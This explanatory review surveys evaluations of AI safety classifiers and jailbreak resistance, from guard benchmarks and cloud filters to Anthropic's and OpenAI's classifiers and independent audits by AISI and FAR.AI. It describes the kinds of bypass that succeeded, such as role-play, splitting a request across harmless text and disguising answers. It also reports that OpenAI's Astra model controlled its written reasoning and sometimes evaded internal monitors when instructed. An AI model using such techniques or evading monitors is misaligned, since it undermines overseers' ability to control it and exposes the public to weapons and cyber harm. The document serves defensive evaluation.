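Wang and colleagues tested 13 guard set-ups protecting an assistant, Llama 3 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. Some of the set-ups were the same guard used first on inputs and then on outputs. They used nine kinds of attack and measured how many attacks succeeded, how many got past the guard, the added delay, the added memory use and the false alarm rate.

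Without a guard, 23.7% of the attacks succeeded on average. The best set-up, which used GuardReasoner as an input filter, reduced this to 13.5%. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The first version of Llama Guard made little difference, with 22.7% of attacks succeeding when it checked inputs and 22.5% when it checked outputs. With SmoothLLM, which scrambles some characters in copies of the request to disrupt fragile attacks, 30.3% succeeded, more than without any protection.

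Llama Guard's results show why testing a guard alone can mislead. As an input filter, it let through 70.4% of the attacks, which would look very poor in a test like Young's. But fewer than a third of those attacks succeeded, because the assistant itself refused most of the rest. Llama Guard mostly caught requests that the assistant would have refused anyway, so it added little protection.

Attacks spread over a whole conversation were much more dangerous. One adaptive method succeeded in 91% of cases without a guard, and at least as often with 11 of the 13 guard set-ups. Against the best defence, it still succeeded in 64% of cases. Some of these guards could read earlier messages in the conversation, but that didn't stop the attacks.

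The team also combined the five measures into one score by converting each to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaging them. Meta's small Prompt Guard came first, although about 60% of attacks got past it. GuardReasoner, used as an input filter, stopped the most attacks but came last of the 13 because it was slow and used a lot of memory.

This ranking depends on giving all five measures equal weight, so delay and memory use make up two fifths of the total. Without those two measures, GuardReasoner as an output filter would rise from eleventh place to first. The score also favours output filters. For an input filter, the second measure counts every attack that the guard lets through, including those the assistant then refuses. For an output filter, it counts only attacks that ended in a harmful answer, so the assistant's refusals improve the guard's score. The separate measures are therefore more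 useful to a deployer than the combined ranking.

This test included the assistant's own refusals, so it was closer to a live product than Young's. But the results depend on which assistant the guard is protecting. Attacks on Vicuna, a second model with weaker safety training, succeeded much more often. A stronger assistant would refuse more attacks by itself, and the rest might be the hardest for the guard to catch. The figures can't be assumed to apply to an assistant released in 2026.

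### A guard that keeps learning

In *GuardrailAgent*, published in November 2026, Chang, Chu and colleagues tested their own system alongside a newer Llama Guard and OpenAI's Moderation service. Their system compares each new request with known jailbreaks. It keeps a collection of past jailbreak prompts, summaries of methods described in research papers, and examples of harmful answers. If the input check misses an attack but the output check catches it, the system can add that prompt to the collection.

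GuardrailAgent detected 87.5% of the jailbreak prompts in WildJailbreak, which the paper describes as gathered from real use. Llama Guard 4 detected 54.0% and OpenAI Moderation 49.2%. A prompt counted as detected if the system flagged the prompt, the assistant's answer or both.

GuardrailAgent's lead is less certain than it looks because its developers ran the comparison themselves and drew the system's collection from widely used jailbreak datasets. If that material closely resembled the test prompts, GuardrailAgent had an advantage similar to that of a model trained on its test data. The result is still useful because the system is designed to recognise known attacks, but it is weaker evidence of how well the system detects attacks with no close precedent. Its detection rate ranged from 70% to 91% on attacks that another language model had repeatedly rewritten. Performance also depends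 on the general-purpose model it uses as a judge. On one set of tests, replacing OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced overall detection from 93.9% to 87.8%.

The extra detection is slow and expensive. GuardrailAgent took an average of 6.8 seconds to check a request and another 3.6 seconds to check the answer, and it cost $0.006 to $0.009 per request. It wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 and 2.2% for OpenAI Moderation. At those rates, 10 million harmless requests would produce about 160,000 false alarms from GuardrailAgent and 10,000 from Llama Guard 4. Running GuardrailAgent on that many requests would cost at least $60,000.

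The paper also provides rare evidence on whether checking both sides of a conversation helps. Chang and colleagues selected jailbreak prompts that had drawn harmful answers from one assistant. As an input filter, Llama Guard 4 missed 40.8% of them. It then caught only 13.7% of the answers to those missed prompts, which raised total detection from 59.2% to 64.8%. Checking answers as well added less than 2 percentage points for OpenAI Moderation. Llama Guard's small gain suggests that its two checks tend to miss the same cases, or that it is much weaker at judging answers than prompts. Either way, a deployer can't assume that using one guard on both sides provides two strong layers of protection.

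The assistants in this test were ChatGLM3-6B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all several years old. The team chose them because their built-in protection was weak, which made the guards' contribution easier to see. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to how the guards compare on known attacks, but not to how often a current assistant would give a harmful answer. *UniGuard* (October 2026) still used the older guards Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 as standard comparisons for its new guard.

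### Filters on three cloud platforms

Unit 42 tested commercial safety filters on three large cloud platforms, using the same language model on each. It turned on every relevant filter at its strictest setting and finished testing before March 10, 2025. Unit 42 sent each platform 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection. It chose those 123 because human reviewers had confirmed that they worked in earlier tests.

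| Platform | Jailbreak prompts blocked at input | Harmless prompts blocked at input | Harmful answers stopped at output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.1% | 9 of 14 |
| 2 | 91% | 0.6% | 13 of 14 |
| 3 | 92% | 13.1% | 8 of 14 |

Platforms 2 and 3 caught nearly the same share of jailbreaks, but Platform 3 blocked more than 20 times as many harmless prompts, mostly mathematics questions. Its filter was therefore worse at distinguishing the two. For Platform 1, Unit 42 reports 65 jailbreaks blocked and 51 missed, which leaves seven of the 123 unaccounted for.

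Of the 71 jailbreak prompts that got past an input filter on one of the platforms, 59 asked the model to play a role. Most of the others hinted at the harmful request without stating it, and two used storytelling. But with the input filters on, the model gave harmful answers to only five of the missed prompts on Platform 1 and to none on the other two platforms.

To test the output filters separately, Unit 42 turned the input filters off. The model refused 109 of the 123 prompts, leaving 14 harmful answers for each platform's filter to catch. Five got through on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and six on Platform 3. The prompts behind them again relied mostly on role-play, often combined with fiction or an innocent-sounding purpose. With only 14 answers, these differences don't support a firm ranking of the platforms. Because the model itself refused most of the prompts, a customer who used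 the same filters with a model that refuses less often could see many more harmful answers.

Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in showing that built-in filters leave gaps, since it sells products meant to fill them. Platform 2 did well on every measure, so the results don't all favour that message. But Unit 42 didn't name the platforms, so outsiders can't repeat the test on the same products and customers can't tell which result applies to them.

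The study still comes closer than the others to what a business would have bought in early 2025. Its settings were unusual, though. A customer who found Platform 3 blocking one in eight harmless requests would probably relax the filter and accept more misses. The study also used a fixed set of public jailbreaks. By the rule of three, no harmful answers to 123 prompts on Platforms 2 and 3 would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 2.4%, but only for similar prompts.

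## Safety classifiers built into frontier assistants

Anthropic and OpenAI build their own classifiers for their assistants and aim the strongest ones at a few severe dangers. Anthropic's best-documented system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's covers biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A filter with a narrow subject can be strict without blocking much of what ordinary users ask. Outsiders can download Llama Guard but not these classifiers, so most published figures come from the companies.

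### Written rules and synthetic examples

A classifier needs many labelled examples to learn from. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company produces them. The company starts with a constitution, a list of principles that define which kinds of content to allow and which to block. It would allow a recipe for mustard, for instance, but not one for mustard gas. Anthropic then has Claude write many requests and answers in every allowed and forbidden category. The company translates some of them into other languages and rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the subject in unfamiliar wording. To reduce false alarms, it adds a fixed set of harmless requests from a contractor.

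Anthropic uses this material to train an input classifier and an output classifier, which scores the answer while the model is still producing it. When someone discovers a new kind of attack, the company can revise the constitution, generate new examples and retrain, which is much quicker than waiting for real cases to accumulate.

### The first bounty and the 10,000-prompt test

Anthropic first tested a prototype of the classifiers in a bounty program in 2024. Participants received ten forbidden questions and could use any technique to get answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the classifiers protected. The top reward of $15,000 required a single bypass that got detailed answers to all ten questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, about 16 hours each, and none found such a bypass.

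The prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical. To win, a bypass also had to work on all ten questions, although one that worked on nine would still worry any defender.

Anthropic then built a lighter version and tested it automatically with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. Against a later release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% of the prompts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would have succeeded against the model alone. They increased the computation required by 23.7%. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

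All these figures come from Anthropic, and the 4.4% comes from a fixed set of test prompts that included attacks designed to get past classifiers. But Anthropic generated both the test prompts and the training examples, so the two may have resembled each other more than either resembles what a determined outside attacker would write.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close, and it paid the four a total of $55,000. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours on the task, and all participants together spent more than 10,000 hours.

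The demonstration was easier to attack than a real product would be. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and retrained the classifiers on what it found. The grader was imperfect and produced refusals instead of grades for about 1% of submissions, but Anthropic calculated that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of the results.

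### Reading the answer together with the question

In a second bounty, which ran until May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), whose authors all work at Anthropic, later reported tests of the two-classifier design on the same model. In 695,000 attempts, testers found 13 high-risk bypasses, defined in the paper as those that worked on more than five of eight forbidden questions. An answer counted if an automatic judge found in it at least half the relevant detail that an unguarded model would give. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the testers estimated that those four took an average of 27 hours to find.

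Two kinds of attack worked because each classifier checked either the user's input or the model's output, but not both. In one, the user scattered the parts of a harmful request through harmless material, so the input classifier didn't block it. In the other, the user got the model to disguise its answer, which looked harmless to an output classifier that didn't have the question.

Such disguises can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two of these attacks. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive unreliable instructions. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find another that does less damage to the answers.

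Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the question and then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it, taking the question into account. Testers found two high-risk bypasses in 226,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four, so the difference could easily be luck. One of the two bypasses worked on all eight questions and took 100 hours to find. The exchange classifier also used 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced.

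To reduce compute, Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front of the large one. The small one screens every exchange and passes on the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic. Because it doesn't block anything itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. With other engineering improvements, this two-stage system used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Testers found five high-risk bypasses in 569,000 attempts.

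No participant in the bounty found a bypass that worked on all eight questions. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Classifiers that read activations

The small classifier uses about 77% of the two-stage system's compute. It needs about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one, but it runs on every exchange, while the large one runs on a tenth of them. The best way to save money is therefore to replace the small classifier with something that uses less compute.

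An activation classifier reuses computation that the assistant has already done. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its many layers. These activations carry information about the text, including its subject. The classifier does a small calculation on them, whereas a separate guard model has to process the whole conversation again.

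Anthropic uses the simplest kind, a linear probe. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

p = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at one token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving in computation with two of Google's open models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

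Training a probe is harder than running one, because each training label applies to a whole conversation while the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to discuss a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 50% for the shared paragraph, since half of the examples that contain it are labeled "harmful".

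Anthropic made two changes. It averaged the probe's totals over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger a block. It also weighted the error at each token during training in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the averaged total at that token and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the weighting favours high scores. A low score on a harmless paragraph then adds almost nothing to the training loss, even if the conversation later turns harmful, while a high score anywhere in a harmless conversation adds a lot. This matches how the filter works in practice, because one high score is enough to cut off an answer.

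The company compared the probe with its text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks. It set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the best probe, which did better than the small text classifier and almost as well as the large one. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests. The 1.4% figure may be too low, since the test counted an attack as stopped if the probe raised an alarm at any point in the answer, even if harmful text had already appeared.

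A probe and a text classifier work better together than either does alone. Their scores on the attacks were less closely correlated than those of the two text classifiers, which suggests that they make different mistakes. Adding a second classifier that uses a different kind of evidence seems to help more than running the same guard twice, which added little for Llama Guard.

Only someone who runs a model can read its activations, so a business that uses an assistant through another company's service can't add its own activation classifier. Activation patterns also differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. Adapting a text classifier to a new model takes much less work.

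### What the later versions achieved

In Anthropic's final design, a probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier. The decision depends on a weighted average of the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems in all.

| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | High-risk bypasses found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
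| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small and large text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. The 2025 version added about 24% to the cost of running the model. If the older design added the same percentage, the new one adds less than 1%.

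The evidence on security is weaker. Testers made 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk bypass, after 30 hours, and none that worked on all eight questions. But at the exchange classifier's rate, that many attempts would have produced only about two bypasses, so the result doesn't show that the final system is stronger. Together, the three newer systems had 8 bypasses in about 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. That is better evidence of an improvement, although the systems protected different models and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards over the course of testing.

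The paper compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. The table gives a fairer comparison because it uses the paper's own version of the older design, and it shows a smaller improvement. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two before it. Anthropic measured the 0.05% by running the system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic in December 2025. At that rate, 10 million requests would produce about 5,000 refusals, most of them probably false alarms.

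### Fable 5 sends flagged requests to a weaker model

Anthropic's apps pass many of the requests flagged on Claude Fable 5 to a weaker Opus model, so a user whose innocent question is flagged often gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. Because each false alarm does less harm, Anthropic can set a stricter threshold than customers would otherwise tolerate, as it did for biology at launch.

When the classifier catches a dangerous request, the request still goes to a weaker language model. Protection therefore depends on that model's safeguards and its more limited knowledge.

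Before the launch, Anthropic held a bounty in which participants spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the figure comes from the developer and is smaller than the 3,000 hours of attacks that the 2024 prototype withstood. Attackers found a universal jailbreak for the 2025 demonstration after several thousand hours of combined effort, and experts outside the bounty later defeated the two-stage system tested in it.

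### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of protection against cyber misuse: the model's refusals, classifiers that check the conversation, and offline detection, which looks for misuse in past activity. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI mainly strengthened the classifiers. It added activation classifiers for cyber misuse and extended the system to cover universal jailbreaks found by its automated red-teaming. For GPT-6 Astra, it concentrated on the model's refusals and on detecting misuse that spreads over several conversations. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

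The fast classifiers in OpenAI's first stage check only whether a conversation is on a given topic, whereas Anthropic's probe checks for harmful exchanges. OpenAI runs text-based and activation-based versions, and a flag from either sends the conversation to a slower reasoning model. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising an attack, so this stage may be harder to evade, but it also sends many ordinary conversations to the second stage, which uses more compute. In OpenAI's tests, the second stage performed about as well for Astra as for GPT-5.5, so most of the progress OpenAI reports for Astra comes from the model itself.

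OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is the only source for these figures, and they measure the model's refusals, not the whole product.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two models. According to the system card, OpenAI builds its fixed jailbreak tests from prompts that other AI systems wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. An earlier model is bound to do badly on these prompts, and OpenAI warns that such scores don't represent performance on real traffic. To check whether Astra had only learned to recognise the attacks it was trained on, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking system that it had not used in training.

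Even 91.5% would be weak protection if it were the only layer. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI separately tests resistance to persistent attackers, using an automated opponent that adapts over several turns. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

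In biology, OpenAI reports that the share of safe responses to the most severe requests rose from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.8% for Astra. For dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, it rose from 91.1% to 97.0%. The share of harmless requests refused in the same tests doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents Astra as better both at handling harmful requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. The biology results contradict the claim about refusals, though it may be true when all subjects are combined.

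### Different rules for different accounts

For accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally answer, and the monitoring system examines more of the account's history. OpenAI trained this stricter behaviour into the model and can switch it on.

Daybreak Blue is the more permissive setting for vetted security specialists. In one OpenAI test, Astra had to write programs proving that software flaws were exploitable, which defenders do to decide which repairs are urgent. It completed 2.4% of these tasks under the standard rules and 92% with Daybreak Blue. This gap is larger than almost any difference between models in the company's safety tests, so an audit of Astra's cyber safeguards has to state which kind of account it used. Daybreak Blue still leaves some safeguards in place. Even with this access, Astra fully completed only 3.5%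 of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

Offline detection rests on the assumption that attackers need more than one answer. OpenAI argues that a single dangerous answer is less worrying than it seems, because someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help with many steps. Each further request gives the company another chance to detect the misuse.

This reasoning is weaker for cyberattacks, where a few correct answers may be enough. An attacker can also split the work among several accounts or take over a trusted user's account, and OpenAI's threat analysis includes both possibilities. Tests that score one answer at a time can't measure how well offline detection works.

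### What OpenAI's own attackers found

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI retested it and its safeguards with jailbreaks from earlier models. None of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks, or systematic variations on them, produced a working attack on OpenAI's benchmark of real software flaws. Automated searches for new techniques found further jailbreaks that got help with developing attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. The private firms it hired found none that met its criteria for a serious jailbreak, which are based on how much forbidden help a bypass obtains and how much it weakens the model. OpenAI still expects any system of this kind to have some universal jailbreaks, and says it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

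Astra also has a monitor for harmful actions that the model takes without being asked. It reads the model's written reasoning as well as its actions and can pause a task. It runs alongside the task instead of checking each step in advance, so some harm may occur before it intervenes. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to. Safeguards that rely on this reasoning may therefore become less dependable as models improve.

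### A weaker model behind the same classifiers

New versions of a model don't always have stronger safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports that OpenAI noticed both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, then adjusted how they respond to high-risk requests. Mowshowitz thinks the adjustment only partly solved the problem.

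SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a related weakness, found before the model's November 2026 release. With its biology classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused the requests in one of SecureBio's tests. GPT-6 Astra had not behaved this way under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

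With the full production safeguards on, every version SecureBio tested had refused these requests from the beginning. The model's own failure to refuse would therefore have mattered only if someone got past the classifiers.

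## What independent audits of deployed assistants found

Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests of their newest safeguards found few or no universal jailbreaks, but outside experts have had more success. When the AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested.

### Ten minutes for one system, seven hours for another

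To test its biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute's experts unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse and the private reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections and account enforcement so the testers could examine one part of the system at a time. Without this access, an equally skilled outsider would probably need longer, and a novice much longer.

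The institute sets a fairly high bar for success. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by its researcher Xander Davies, describes a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user carry out a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. According to the institute, the jailbreaks it has found produce forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards. That makes them more serious than some of the attacks on Anthropic's classifiers, which disguised the model's answers and made them much less accurate.

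The institute's main comparison covers two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that made the first system answer requests about biological misuse. Getting such answers from the second took an expert more than seven hours and required developing a new jailbreak. The British government described "huge strides" in safeguards in its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

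Two systems aren't enough to establish a trend, though. The institute didn't name them, and it also found very different times for two recent models from different companies, so part of the 40-fold difference may reflect which companies built the systems rather than how much the industry improved in six months.

The subject of the request also made a large difference. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies have concentrated on a few severe dangers, and the institute notes that categories with few innocent uses are easier to block without hindering legitimate users. Coverage was uneven even within a category, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

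The institute found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better. It compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public contest in which people tried to misuse AI agents. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. The comparison used one capability test and a selected set of attacks, so noise in either could hide a stronger relationship. But the result fits the institute's explanation that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

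The institute still considers strong safeguards worthwhile. Models with a given ability quickly become cheaper to build, so someone will probably soon offer that ability without safeguards. Good filters on the most capable and widely used systems can delay this and give defenders time to prepare.

### Later tests of two OpenAI models

In 2026 the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version.

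The institute tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the system in response to the findings from each. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some of them got the model to complete long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them, with no apparent loss of ability. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

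The testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A real attacker would learn only that something had blocked the request. The testers' access probably shortened the work considerably, so "within hours" reflects what a very well-informed expert can do.

OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks in the same model, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automated attacks. With the safeguards running, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a benchmark of software flaws when attacked with the best jailbreak from this search, and none after OpenAI's repairs. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. The 0% result after the repairs applies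 only to that one jailbreak, and the institute's experts kept finding new ones.

OpenAI reported that, on deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of the cyber cases, which may explain why cyber was the weak point. The system card doesn't say whether the institute also looked for biology jailbreaks in these rounds, so its success in cyber doesn't show that cyber was easier to jailbreak than biology.

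OpenAI also estimates that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. That can be true even though experts broke the safeguards in hours, because most misuse doesn't come from experts. The times experts needed to break GPT-5.6's safeguards don't apply to GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI has since strengthened the model's own refusals.

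### The same attacks against seven models

FAR.AI's leaderboard ranks models, which the institute's tests don't do because each system faced different attacks. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran the same pool of attacks on seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. They used only the interfaces that these companies offer to programmers.

FAR.AI's test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests for information with little legitimate use, and two outside experts rated each of these. The other half plainly stated a harmful purpose. FAR.AI first tried each of 1,500 combinations of known bypass techniques on eight requests per domain. It tried those that worked on at least half on 24 new requests, and those that passed that round on all 72.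 In this last round, it applied its three-quarters rule for universal jailbreaks to each domain.

The table shows the results for the newest model from each company, with estimated costs for a random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 hand-specified combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
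| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above about $14,000 |

A tester chose the combinations by hand without tailoring them to any particular model, yet 77% worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is more worrying than the dollar figures because someone with the same experience would need only a couple of tries to find one that works.

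The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks in this test, so the difference between companies didn't depend on their latest releases. Timm and colleagues attribute the difference to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. The hand-specified set produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four domains.

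The chemistry and explosives requests were the least certain part of the test set, because the experts sometimes disagreed about how harmful or realistic they were. FAR.AI confirmed that the models refused almost all of these requests without a bypass, which suggests that the companies also regarded them as forbidden.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that attackers who fail with one assistant will try another, so public safety depends heavily on the least protected capable model they can reach. The argument is strongest when that model is about as useful as the better-protected ones, but this audit didn't compare their usefulness. There are also easier targets than Grok. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reports that low-skilled attackers got past the built-in safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98% to 100% of cases in every domain. A public jailbreak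 for its predecessor still worked unchanged.

FAR.AI left out methods that adapt to the target because they cost more to run, although it acknowledges they can be particularly effective against the most robust systems. The zeros for Claude and GPT are therefore good evidence that common public techniques no longer work reliably on them, but weak evidence of how they would hold up against a skilled attacker who keeps adjusting the attack.

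For newer models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. Its November 2026 report on Google's Gemini 4 Neon gives 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 1.4% for chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, ten attempts to get help with chemical weapons would have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once on Gemini 4 Neon and a 13% chance on GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks. Gray Swan has also worked with OpenAI, one of the companies it ranks, on robustness tests for GPT-6 Astra.

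### One harmful request at a time

A model with no universal jailbreak can still answer some harmful requests if an attacker writes a new prompt for each one. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) measured how often this happens with three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1. Franco heads the AI security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin.

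The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, ranging from cyberattacks and child exploitation to insults, copyright infringement and bad financial advice. Many therefore fell outside the severe dangers that the strongest filters cover. Franco sent the requests through a standard programming interface and had no inside information.

An open-weight model with its safety training removed wrote the attacks. In adaptive search, it rewrote each request in several ways and pursued the versions that came closest to succeeding. A simpler method reworded each request persuasively, once, without seeing the target's reply. Franco also tried disguising requests in fixed ways, and a fourth method that repeatedly refined one prompt but wasn't run on all the requests. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed that it was.

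| Result | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Success with one persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Success with fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Share of attempts that got any reply | 91% | 56% | 76% |
| Success with adaptive search, counting only attempts that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

The first two methods covered all 7,826 requests on each model. Their combined success rates were 2.7% for Fable 5, 5.8% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1, so the newest model did worst. The largest change was in persuasion, which produced 33 harmful answers from Fable 5 and 597 from Fable 5.1.

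The attacking model also changed between the two rounds of testing, and a more persuasive attacker would make Fable 5.1 look weaker than it is. Franco argues that this can't explain the whole difference, partly because a stronger attacker should have raised success rates everywhere. But the success rate of adaptive search on child safety requests fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1. Franco also writes that the gap under adaptive search disappears when only attempts that got a reply are counted, but the study's own results show a rise from 9.7% to 12.1%. Franco acknowledges that the size of the decline is uncertain, and it will remain so until someone tests Fable 5 again with the newer attacker.

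Fable 5 returned nothing in 44% of attempts, which may be the most relevant result for filters. Franco interprets this as the model declining to engage, and concludes that much of its advantage under adaptive search comes from refusing more often. But a block by Anthropic's classifiers could look the same, because programmers who connect directly to a Fable model don't get a substitute answer unless they have set one up. If many of the empty replies were blocks, excluding them from the calculation removes the filter's contribution and measures only how the model handles the attempts that get through.

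The results by subject fit this interpretation. Across the two methods, 9.2% of the cybersecurity attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.3% for Fable 5 and 1.2% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic gives its Fable models especially strong cyber safeguards. But the study can't separate the filter's effect from that of the model's own refusals, and Franco warns that the study doesn't model all the protections a finished product might have.

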